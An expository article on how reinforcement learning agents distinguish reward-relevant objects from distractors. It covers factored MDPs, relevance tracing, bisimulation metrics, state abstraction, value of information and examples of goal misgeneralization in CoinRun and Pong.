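# Causal and Non-Causal Objects in Reinforcement Learning: How Agents Separate What Matters from Distractors

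## What makes an object causal or non-causal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. It usually observes many objects, only some of which affect its reward. An object is causal if its state affects the reward the agent can earn, now or later, directly or through other objects, and non-causal otherwise. A non-causal object or feature that the agent observes is called a distractor.

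Agents do not automatically learn to tell causal objects from non-causal ones. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play a simple platform game from its screen images, then changed the game's appearance but not its rules or rewards. A new background or an image filter often sharply reduced the agents' success rate.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ and returns a numerical reward r. The probability of each outcome is p(s′, r | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

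A policy is the agent's rule for acting: in each state s it gives every action a probability π(a | s). The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, and an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards commonly count for less. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the discounted return from time t as

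Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy.

In many tasks the agent sees only an observation of the state, such as a camera image. The observation may leave out parts of the state, and the same state can produce quite different images under different lighting.

This model doesn't require a state to be made of objects; a state could be one long list of numbers. To ask whether an object matters, one first has to break the state into objects, each with attributes such as position, colour, or being open or shut. The factored Markov decision process formalises this by treating the state as a set of parts, each of which depends on only a few others from one step to the next. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement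 Learning*, point out that a model with this structure can explicitly leave irrelevant parts out of its predictions. Extracting the parts from raw pixels is a separate problem, studied in object-centric learning. This field could supply the variables among which causal methods look for structure, as *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

### A room with five objects

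For example, suppose an agent is in a room with a key, a door, a guard, a ball and a lamp. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing through the open door and nothing for anything else. The door starts shut, and the key opens it. The guard walks a fixed patrol whatever the agent does, but the episode ends if the two meet. The agent can kick the ball, which rolls but blocks nothing. The lamp blinks by itself.

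The door is the most directly causal object because the agent earns the reward by passing through it. The key gives no reward itself, but the agent needs it to pass the door, so it affects the value of a state long before any reward arrives. Without the guard and with γ = 0.9, a state has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, if the agent will pass the door on the tenth step from now. Once the agent holds the key and will pass the door on the fifth step, the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the key is out of reach, the value is zero. If the guard is present and catches the agent on half of all attempts, the value at the start drops from 0.39 to about 0.19. The position of the ball and whether the lamp is on have no effect on how much reward the agent can earn.

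Whether the agent can change an object is a separate question. The agent can carry the key and kick the ball, so they are controllable. Its actions don't affect the guard or the lamp, so those are exogenous. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du et al., 2022) combines the two questions into a four-part grid, illustrated by a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and startles a bird. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang et al., 2023) fills the same four categories with examples from driving.

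| In the room | Affects reward? | Controllable? | Wang and colleagues' morning | Liu and colleagues' drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | yes | yes | curtain | the car's own speed and position |
| Guard | yes | no | weather | other vehicles, weather |
| Ball | no | yes | bird | music in the car |
| Lamp | no | no | plane in the distance | remote scenery |

The door belongs in the key's row, since the agent can open it.

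Researchers disagree about the guard's row. Wang and colleagues define information as useful only if it is both controllable and relevant to reward, and treat the rest as noise. This definition works for the curtain, because opening it is the best plan in any weather. It would fail badly in the room, where the right moment to cross depends on the guard's position.

Wang and colleagues let an agent drop an uncontrollable factor if the factor evolves on its own, does not influence the things the agent controls, and affects the reward only through a separate added term. If the reward is rₓ + r_y, where r_y comes from a process that no action affects, the expected sum of r_y is the same under every policy, so adding it to each policy's return does not change their ranking. If the room ran for a fixed number of steps and the agent received a reward of 0.1 for every step with the lamp on, the lamp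 would affect the reward, but the agent could still ignore it when choosing what to do. Wang and colleagues give wind when sailing and traffic lights when driving as examples of uncontrollable things that an agent should not ignore.

Liu and colleagues present their work as a challenge to this view, arguing that a decision must account for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the reward, whether or not the agent can control it. They are plainly right about the guard. But the two groups disagree less than it seems, because a guard who ends the episode on contact violates Wang and colleagues' conditions, so their model would have to keep the guard along with the key and the agent. The short version of Wang and colleagues' claim, that only controllable information matters, is still wrong.

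"Controllable" can also be defined more or less strictly. Liu and colleagues reserve it for variables that an action affects directly in the next step, so they classify surrounding cars as uncontrollable, even though other drivers react when someone cuts in. A looser definition is more useful for objects, where an object is controllable if the agent's actions can change its future, directly or indirectly. The guard on a fixed patrol is exogenous under both definitions, but a guard who chased the agent would be controllable under the looser one, because the agent could lure the guard into a corner.

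### Correlation and intervention

Two things can be correlated without either affecting the other. Suppose a hidden timer controls both the lamp and the guard's patrol, so that the lamp is on whenever the guard is at the far end of the room. In recorded episodes, crossing while the lamp is on would then correlate with success, but switching the lamp on by hand would not move the guard. The timer is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate.

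Switching the lamp by hand is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside and removes the variable's dependence on its usual causes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define interventions precisely using structural causal models. In such a model, each variable is a function of its causes and some unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces one variable's function, for example with a constant, and leaves the other functions unchanged.

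Their clinic example shows how far observing and intervening can come apart. Patients' ages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are spread evenly. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4. Under treatment 1 the cut-off is lower by some amount Δ, so treatment 1 is the worse one. Set Δ to 0.2 and compare:

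| | Recovery in the clinic's records | Recovery if everyone gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 25% | 20% |

The ranking of the treatments in the records is backwards because age affects both which treatment patients receive and whether they recover. Without the patients' ages, an observer could not detect this mistake from the recovery rates.

An agent that learns by acting has an advantage over someone reading records because it chooses its own actions and sees what follows. But it does not intervene on the lamp by doing so. The timer still sets the lamp in every episode, so the misleading correlation stays in the data no matter how many episodes the agent collects.

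### Three uses of "causal"

Papers on this subject use the same word for three properties, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) defines causal objects as those relevant for choosing actions and estimating value, such as goals and obstacles. The floor, by contrast, is non-causal. The agent learns a score between 0 and 1 for each object and uses it to scale attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights its inputs. The paper uses "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, the vectors that the network processes, rather than causal inference. A high score therefore indicates that the network's decision draws on an object, but does not establish how moving that object would affect the reward.

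Other work defines the causal part of a scene as the part that responds to the agent. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" to cover both this and reward relevance. It starts from a world model, a learned model that predicts future states and rewards from actions, and re-encodes the model's representation of each frame into four groups that match the four rows of the first table above. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input.

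Sorting objects only by whether the agent can control them gives a different answer. *CF-JEPA* (2026) describes a method that sorts this way because its training data contain no rewards and so cannot show which objects matter for a task. In the room, this would group the key with the ball and the guard with the lamp. The method aims to maintain good control even when the uncontrollable objects change, which is appropriate for the lamp but dangerous for the guard. *CF-JEPA* itself notes that the split works for background pixels or noise but fails for things that directly interfere with the task.

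Bareinboim and colleagues treat a causal claim as a claim about interventions, whatever variable it concerns. The claim that the agent's kick moves the ball is therefore causal, even though the ball has nothing to do with the reward.

From here on, an object is "causal" if it affects present or future reward, meaning that setting its state differently, and letting everything else run as usual, would change that reward. The key, the door and the guard are causal, but the ball and the lamp are not. The imaginary lamp that gave a reward of 0.1 per step would be causal, even though the agent could ignore it when acting. An object the agent can change is called "controllable", whether or not it is causal. A learned score like Nishimoto and Matsubara's estimates whether an object is causal, and the estimate can be wrong.

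### What can change after training

Separating causal from non-causal objects is meant to help an agent generalise, that is, do well in situations it did not train on. Kirk and colleagues concentrate on the zero-shot case, in which the agent gets no further training and no data from the new situation. They describe each version of a task by a context, a setting that stays fixed during an episode and determines the level. In the game collection Procgen, for example, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. The generalisation gap is the drop in return from training contexts to test contexts. A small gap does not necessarily mean that a policy is good, since one that acts at random does equally badly in both.

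A new situation can differ from the old one in several ways. The room might contain new distractors, such as a second lamp or a moving poster. Its appearance might change, with a blue key in place of a yellow one, or its layout might change, with the key or a wall in a different place. The rules or rewards might also change, so that the key no longer fits or the agent now earns its reward of 1 for kicking the ball into a corner.

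When only the look of things changes, Cherepanov and colleagues speak of visual generalisation. The states, the rules and the rewards stay fixed, and only the images differ. For a policy that reacts to the current image alone, they prove that such a change can do harm through a single channel. If O(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o, the agent's behaviour in that state is

π′(a | s) = Σₒ O(o | s) π(a | o).

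Repainting the room changes only O, so any loss of return comes from the same policy choosing different actions in the same states. The size of the loss varies widely, even among changes that affect only O. In the tests, changing the appearance of the agent's own character reduced return comparatively little, while new backgrounds caused it to collapse.

Other changes affect the task itself. Kirk and colleagues use driving to distinguish the kinds of change: a new city changes the car's starting states, weather and daylight change what its sensors pick up, a different road surface changes how it responds, and a new destination changes the reward. Wibowo and colleagues list five components that can shift: the starting states, the observations, how the policy turns into executed actions, the transition rules, and the rewards. They found that the ranking of methods depended on which component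 shifted, and no method was best for all five. An agent that copes with repainted walls may still fail when the floor gets slippery. Jha and colleagues test several kinds of change, using six altered versions of familiar tasks, each with a new background, object or maze layout, and four new environments with their own rules and rewards.

These changes also differ in whether they alter which objects are causal. Repainting a room leaves the causal objects the same. A new layout can change them, because a ball that blocks nothing in an open room can block a narrow corridor. If the agent is now rewarded for kicking the ball, the ball becomes causal and the key no longer is. An agent that had learned to ignore the ball would be worse prepared for that task than one that had never learned to tell causal and non-causal objects apart.

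## Formal tests of whether an object matters

A new reward or layout can change which objects are causal, so a test for causal objects has to start from a specific task. A short algorithm can then find every object that could affect the reward, given a full description of the task's rewards and transition rules.

### The graph of a factored task

Write the state of a factored Markov decision process as a list of variables, s = (x₁, …, xₙ), and call the few current variables that affect a variable's next value its parents. The transition probabilities then split into a product:

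p(s′ | s, a) = p(x₁′ | parents of x₁′, a) × … × p(xₙ′ | parents of xₙ′, a)

In the standard form, found in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), the reward also splits into a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables. Factoring saves a great deal of space, because a problem with ten yes-or-no variables otherwise needs a table of about a million transition probabilities for every action, as Dearden and Boutilier point out in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*.

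Such a task is usually drawn as a dynamic Bayesian network. It has one column of variables for the present and another for the next time step, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. If no arrow runs from the lamp to the door, knowing whether the lamp is on doesn't help predict the door's state one step later, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains.

For the room, the list needs two entries besides the five objects: the agent's position, and whether the guard has caught the agent.

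| Variable | Parents of its next value | Enters the reward directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | agent's position, door | yes |
| Door | door, key, agent's position | yes |
| Caught or not | caught or not, agent's position, guard | yes |
| Key | key, agent's position | no |
| Guard | guard | no |
| Ball | ball, agent's position | no |
| Lamp | lamp | no |

The value of a state doesn't split up as neatly as the transitions do. According to *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013), the value generally depends on every variable that influences reward, directly or indirectly, and the dependence has no simple form. For instance, holding the key has half the value if the guard catches the agent on half of all attempts, so the value of a state can't be calculated by scoring each object separately and adding the scores.

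### Tracing back from the reward

A variable matters if it affects the reward or the next value of another variable that matters. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) give much the same recursive definition in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*.

Dearden and Boutilier count a variable as relevant if it appears in the reward or is a parent of a relevant variable. They take the smallest set that satisfies this rule. Otherwise, two lamps that switch each other on could each count as relevant because the other does, even if neither affects the reward. Their algorithm starts with the variables in the reward, adds their parents, then the parents of those, and stops when a pass adds nothing.

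In the room, the algorithm starts with the agent's position, the door and whether the guard has caught the agent. The next pass adds the key, because it affects the door, and the guard, because the guard can catch the agent. The pass after that adds nothing, so the algorithm leaves out the ball and the lamp. It follows only arrows into relevant variables, so the arrow from the agent to the ball doesn't make the ball relevant. The search takes little computation because its running time grows with the number of relevant variables and the length of the action descriptions, rather than with the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no variable.

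A state can be written as (x, y), where x holds the relevant variables and y holds all the others. An agent loses nothing by ignoring y if it meets Thomas Dietterich's two conditions for irrelevance. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) restates them. First, y must not influence x. The next x has probability P(x′ | x, a) whatever y is, and the next y has probability P(y′ | x, y, a), independently of the next x. Second, the reward must depend only on x, the action a and the next x, not on y.

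Value iteration computes the optimal value by starting from V₀ = 0 and repeatedly looking one step further ahead. Suppose that after k rounds the estimate Vₖ depends on x alone, as V₀ trivially does. Then the next estimate is

Vₖ₊₁(x, y) = maxₐ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) [R(x, a, x′) + γVₖ(x′)] · Σ_y′ P(y′ | x, y, a)

The last sum adds up the probabilities of all possible next values of y, so it equals 1 and y disappears. By induction, no estimate depends on y, and neither does the optimal value that the estimates converge to. The same holds for the value of each action, so some optimal policy does not depend on y.

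Dearden and Boutilier prove a more general result, which also covers dropping variables that matter a little. If merged states differ in immediate reward by at most δ, the optimal value in the reduced problem is off by at most δ / (2(1 − γ)). Setting δ = 0 gives the result above.

Their example is a robot that fetches coffee, described by six yes-or-no variables and therefore 64 states. At each step it gets 0.8 if its user has coffee and another 0.2 if the robot is dry. Tracing back from both rewards makes all six variables relevant. Tracing back from the coffee reward alone leaves three: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, and whether the robot is in the office. This reduced problem has 8 states and took 2% as long to solve as the full one. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows an error of up to 2. The error reaches 2 once the user has coffee, when the true values are 20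 for a dry robot and 16 for a wet one but the reduced problem gives 18 for both. The reduced policy still chose a worse action in only one of the 64 states, where the robot should have picked up an umbrella before going out in the rain.

The rule can keep variables that have little or no effect on the return, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. The result also depends on how someone describes the task. In the coffee example, if a single list had described a move's effects on both the robot's location and whether it gets wet, the rule would have kept the rain and the umbrella, although neither affects the chance of delivering coffee. The rule can't drop a variable that matters if the description is correct and the agent can observe all of x.

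### Comparing whole states

The graph treats a variable as relevant in every state or in none, so it keeps the key even in states where the door is open and cannot be shut. Bisimulation compares individual states, so it can merge "door open, key in hand" with "door open, key on the floor" and still distinguish having the key from not having it when the door is shut.

Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

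r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C of bisimilar states,

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing somewhere in C. The name comes from the idea that each of two bisimilar systems can simulate the other, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains. A grouping that merges nothing also meets these conditions, so the interesting one is the coarsest.

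One can find this grouping by starting with all states in a single group and splitting groups until both conditions hold. In the room without the guard, the agent has three actions: grab the key, unlock the door, and walk through. Each action succeeds whenever it is possible. The four situations are no key, key in hand, door open, and finished. With γ = 0.9, their optimal values are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.

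"Door open" splits off first, because it is the only state where walking through the door earns a reward of 1. "Key in hand" splits off next, because unlocking the door leads to "door open". Then "no key" separates from "finished", because grabbing the key leads to "key in hand". Adding the lamp doubles the number of states to eight, but there are still four groups, because whether the room is lit never affects an action's reward or which group it leads to.

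Exact bisimulation is fragile. If grabbing the key succeeds 80% of the time from the left and 79% from the right, the two positions are no longer bisimilar, although they are almost interchangeable. Since such probabilities usually come from estimates, exact equality is rare in practice. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

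d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts compared with the present, and the natural choice is c = γ. W measures how far apart the two distributions over next states are. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the states, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving one unit of probability from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work. W is known as the Kantorovich metric, the Wasserstein distance or the earth mover's distance.

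Because W depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation. If c is below 1, the equation has only one solution, and starting with d = 0 for every pair of states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to it. In that solution, the distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

Suppose the lamp will be on at the next step with probability 0.7 from one state and 0.2 from another, and nothing else differs. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.5 of the probability from lamp-on to lamp-off states. The distance between these states is 0, so W is also 0. A measure that compared the probability of each state separately would give 0.5. For the two positions from which the agent can grab the key, W is 0.01 times the distance between having the key and not having it, if the agent ends up in the same spot either way.

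With c = 0.9, the distances between the room's situations follow from one another:

| Pair of situations | Action that separates them most | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| door open, finished | walk through | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| key in hand, finished | unlock | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| no key, finished | grab | 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 |
| no key, door open | walk through | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.081 ≈ 0.173 |
| no key, key in hand | unlock | 0.9 × 0.173 ≈ 0.156 |

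The last row is the most important. When the door is shut, every action gives an immediate reward of 0 with or without the key, so a test based only on immediate rewards would discard the key. The metric places the two situations 0.156 apart because they can lead to different rewards later, while states that differ only in the lamp are 0 apart.

If c is at least γ, the optimal values of two states at distance d differ by at most d / (1 − c), so a small distance guarantees similar values. The bound is much less informative when the distance is large. For the key, it is 1.56, while the actual gap in value is 0.09 and no value in the room exceeds 1.

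The slack arises because the metric adds up differences in reward even when they favor different agents. Suppose both agents, one with the key and one without, perform the same five actions: unlock, walk through, grab, unlock, walk through. The agent with the key earns its reward on the second step, and the other agent earns the same reward on the fifth. In a comparison of returns, the later reward would cancel most of the earlier one, but the metric adds the two differences, which gives 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9⁴) ≈ 0.156. This makes the metric a poor measure of how much the key matters, although it is still a good test of whether the key matters at all.

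In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) interpret bisimulation distances as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks actions that expose differences in reward, and a matcher responds to keep those differences small. In the ordinary metric, the matcher must repeat the challenger's action and can choose only how to pair up random outcomes. The lax bisimulation metric, a variant, lets the matcher respond with a different action, so a room and its mirror image can have a distance of 0 even though left and right are swapped.

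The game also defines a distance for tasks without discounting, including many where the agent just has to reach a goal. In these tasks c = 1, and the factor (1 − c) is dropped because it would erase the rewards. Walking into the shut door changes neither "no key" nor "key in hand", so the equation for the distance x between them becomes x = max(2, x), which holds for any x of at least 2. The game has a single value, 2, which is the total difference the challenger can force with the five actions above. In other undiscounted tasks the value can be infinite, and Zurek and colleagues work out which structures keep it finite.

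The exact metric takes a lot of computation. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012), computing it took 41 seconds for a grid world of 36 states at a discount of 0.9 and failed for one of 100 states. Estimating W from ten sampled transitions per state and action took about ten minutes on the larger grid, and merging states by the estimated distances worked almost as well as using the exact ones. An agent that sees images faces vastly more states, so methods for images train a neural network to approximate the distances.

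### How much an abstraction has to preserve

A state abstraction is a mapping that treats certain states as the same, and bisimulation is a strict way to choose which states to merge. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges abstractions into five levels by what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the results. The three levels that matter most here use the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates these values from experience.

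| What merged states share | Does planning on merged states give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The model: rewards, and transitions between groups | yes | yes |
| Q*(s, a) for every action | yes | yes |
| Only the best action | not always | not always |

Returning the guard to the example shows how the first two levels differ. The agent stands before the open door, and the guard will reach the agent in five steps in one state and six in the other. The agent can leave at once or wait one step and then leave, and each choice has the same return in both states, so the states have the same optimal action values. They aren't bisimilar, because an agent that waited five steps would be caught in the first state but not in the second. Bisimulation compares states under every sequence of actions, including bad ones, which makes it safe but also makes it keep details that no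 good policy would use.

Merging states that share only their best action is riskier. Suppose the agent must first choose between two corridors, and only the left one leads to a reward. Once inside either corridor, the best action is to keep walking, so this rule merges them. A planner using the merged state can't tell which corridor leads to the reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this kind of grouping to Jong and Stone, who called it policy irrelevance.

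Walsh and colleagues illustrate the levels with a small grid world whose states record two coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, and the penalty for it grows with the colour's current value. Preserving Q* therefore requires X, Y and the colour. No good plan uses that action, so an intermediate level, which preserves the best action and its value, needs only X and Y. Preserving only the best action requires just X, but planning with X alone gives a worse policy. None of the three levels needs the counter. At the intermediate level, planning and Q-learning both yield an optimal policy, but the Q-learning values may not converge.

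The imaginary lamp that adds 0.1 to the reward at each step falls under the riskiest level, because an abstraction that drops it preserves the best action but not the return. Dropping the lamp is harmless because no action affects it, whereas in the corridors the agent's own choice caused the difference between the merged states.

### When relevance changes

All of these tests assume fixed rewards and rules, and changing either can change which objects tracing back identifies as relevant. If someone removes the lock, the arrow from key to door disappears and the key is no longer relevant. If the ball can block the way, a new arrow runs from the ball to the agent's position, so the ball becomes relevant. If the reward is for kicking the ball into a corner, the search starts from the ball but still reaches the door and the key through the agent's position. Both therefore count as relevant,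 even though an agent that kicks the ball around inside the room needs neither.

Relevance also varies between situations within a single task. *CAMPs* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020) observes that the recursive rule often removes too few variables to be useful, since most variables can affect the reward under some sequence of actions. It therefore makes relevance depend on a context, which is a restriction the agent places on its own behaviour. For a household robot that stays indoors, the weather is irrelevant. If the guard patrols only the north half of the room, an agent that commits to the south half can plan without considering the guard.

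Because the planner treats any step outside the context as infinitely bad, it will find no way to the reward if the key lies in the north half. Chitnis and colleagues accept such losses to make planning faster, and train a neural network to pick contexts where the gain in speed outweighs the lost reward.

Whether an object matters can also depend on the starting state. *Task Scoping* (2020) separates variables that are irrelevant from any starting state from those that are irrelevant only from the given one. The lamp is irrelevant from any starting state, while the key is irrelevant if the door starts open. The door is still relevant in that case, because the plan would fail if it swung shut, even though no good plan would touch it. *Task Scoping* has a separate category for variables like this, which must keep their value.

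Kokel and colleagues split a task into stages and trace back from each stage's reward to find the facts relevant to that stage. In a taxi game, picking up a passenger and dropping one off have separate lists of relevant facts. Agents trained this way needed far fewer samples than agents trained with the comparison methods, and some of what they learned carried over when the number of passengers changed from one to two.

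### Objects that inform without causing

The proof that irrelevant variables can be dropped assumed that the agent observes all the relevant ones. Suppose instead that the guard and the timer from the earlier example are both hidden. The timer controls the guard and the lamp, so that the lamp is on exactly when the guard is at the far end. The guard is equally likely to be at the near end or the far end. The agent has to cross once, at one of the two ends, and earns 1 if the guard is at the other end.

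An agent that ignores the lamp succeeds half the time, whichever end it picks. An agent that crosses at the near end when the lamp is on and at the far end when it is off always succeeds. Watching the lamp therefore raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The lamp is still a non-causal object because it affects nothing.

The quantity at stake is the value of information, the rise in the best achievable return when the agent can observe something before it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for it that uses only a graph. Their causal influence diagrams have ordinary variables, a decision and one or more rewards. Arrows between variables stand for causal influence, and arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. For the crossing, the arrows are:

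- timer → lamp and timer → guard
- guard → reward and crossing → reward
- lamp → crossing, because the agent sees the lamp

The test asks whether information can flow from the observation to the reward along some path, in whichever direction the arrows point. A known variable blocks the path if it sits in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or is a common cause (A ← B → C). A common effect (A → B ← C) works the other way round: it blocks the path unless B, or something that B affects, is known. An observation X is useless if no open path connects it with the rewards that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In symbols, X is useless when

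X ⊥ U_D | (observations of D, and D itself, without X)

where D is the decision and U_D stands for the rewards downstream of it.

The path runs from the lamp back to the timer, then to the guard and the reward. The agent observes neither the timer nor the guard, so the path is open and the lamp may be worth watching. If the agent could see the guard, the path would close and the lamp would be useless again. This is why tracing back from the reward was safe when the agent could see everything relevant.

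The same test applies to the lamp that adds a reward of 0.1 per step in a room where it signals nothing. The decision cannot affect the reward that this lamp affects, so the test marks the lamp as not worth observing. Together, the two lamps show that being causal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an object to be worth observing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the test is complete for a single decision, so no other test based on the graph alone could rule out more observations. A positive result means only that the observation has value for some choice of probabilities and rewards. For example, if the guard always stood at the far end, the graph would be the same, but observing the lamp would have no value.

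An agent in the room usually makes many decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the single-decision result to this case by deleting useless observations one at a time, since each deletion can make another observation useless. The proof covers agents that can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules they followed earlier, including any agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. The proof does not cover the value of remembering one's own past actions. The test can mark such a memory as useful when it isn't, because an agent that has settled on an action in advance doesn't need to look it up.

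How to test whether an object matters is still a partly open question for agents that forget important observations. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but the necessity of the others has not yet been proved. This gap matters for reinforcement learning because a policy that reacts only to the current image has no memory of earlier ones.

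Bisimulation can also handle the hidden guard if it compares histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, instead of states. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines two histories as equivalent if every action gives the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent histories. A history that ends with the lamp on and one that ends with it off predict different rewards for crossing at the near end, so they belong to different groups. An abstraction built this way would keep the lamp when the guard is hidden and drop it when the guard is in view.

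Relying on the lamp makes the agent's behaviour depend on things it never sees. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if setting that variable from outside can change the decision. They give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades, where race affects which high school a student attends. The best predictor uses the applicant's high school but not gender, and it responds to race through the school, even without observing race. In the same way, the agent that reads the lamp responds to the timer. It also responds to the lamp itself, although the guard does not. If someone leaves the lamp permanently on, the agent's success rate falls from 100% to 50%, and if someone reverses the wiring, the guard catches the agent every time.

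## Why trained policies come to depend on irrelevant objects

An agent has a good reason to watch the lamp when it can't see the guard, but trained agents often rely on irrelevant objects even when they can see everything they need. This usually happens because relying on the wrong object worked as well, or nearly as well, in training as relying on the right one.

### Features that always accompany the reward

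Suppose that in every training room the lamp hangs beside the door. A policy of walking to the lamp then produces the same actions and return as a policy of walking to the door. No amount of training in these rooms can favour the right policy, so the agent will learn whichever is easier.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the original game, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right, next to the end wall. The researchers trained agents on levels like this, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally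 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, in which the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

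Langosco and colleagues also tested what their agents had learned instead. Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. They compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there. The critic gave high estimates at the wall while the actor just went right, so the two parts had picked up different irrelevant features.

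Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. They tested agents in mazes with keys and chests, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of the keys. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys are causal objects here, but surplus keys add nothing to the return.

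In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Colour and shape had identified the goal equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method.

A little variety in training can be enough to break the link between a reward and its usual location. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more reliably. The incentive to do so was tiny, because if a policy that ignores the coin still hits it 55.5% of the time, it misses the coin in only 44.5% of those levels, or about 0.9% of all levels. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level also produced agents that could find it anywhere. But in a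 maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Researchers had used the Atari game Pong as a standard test for years before anyone noticed that it contains an unintended, misleading correlation. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a short delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

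Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. These agents compute named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and then choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree positioned the agent's paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle was a steadier signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

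To see whether ordinary deep networks did the same, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The scores of both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

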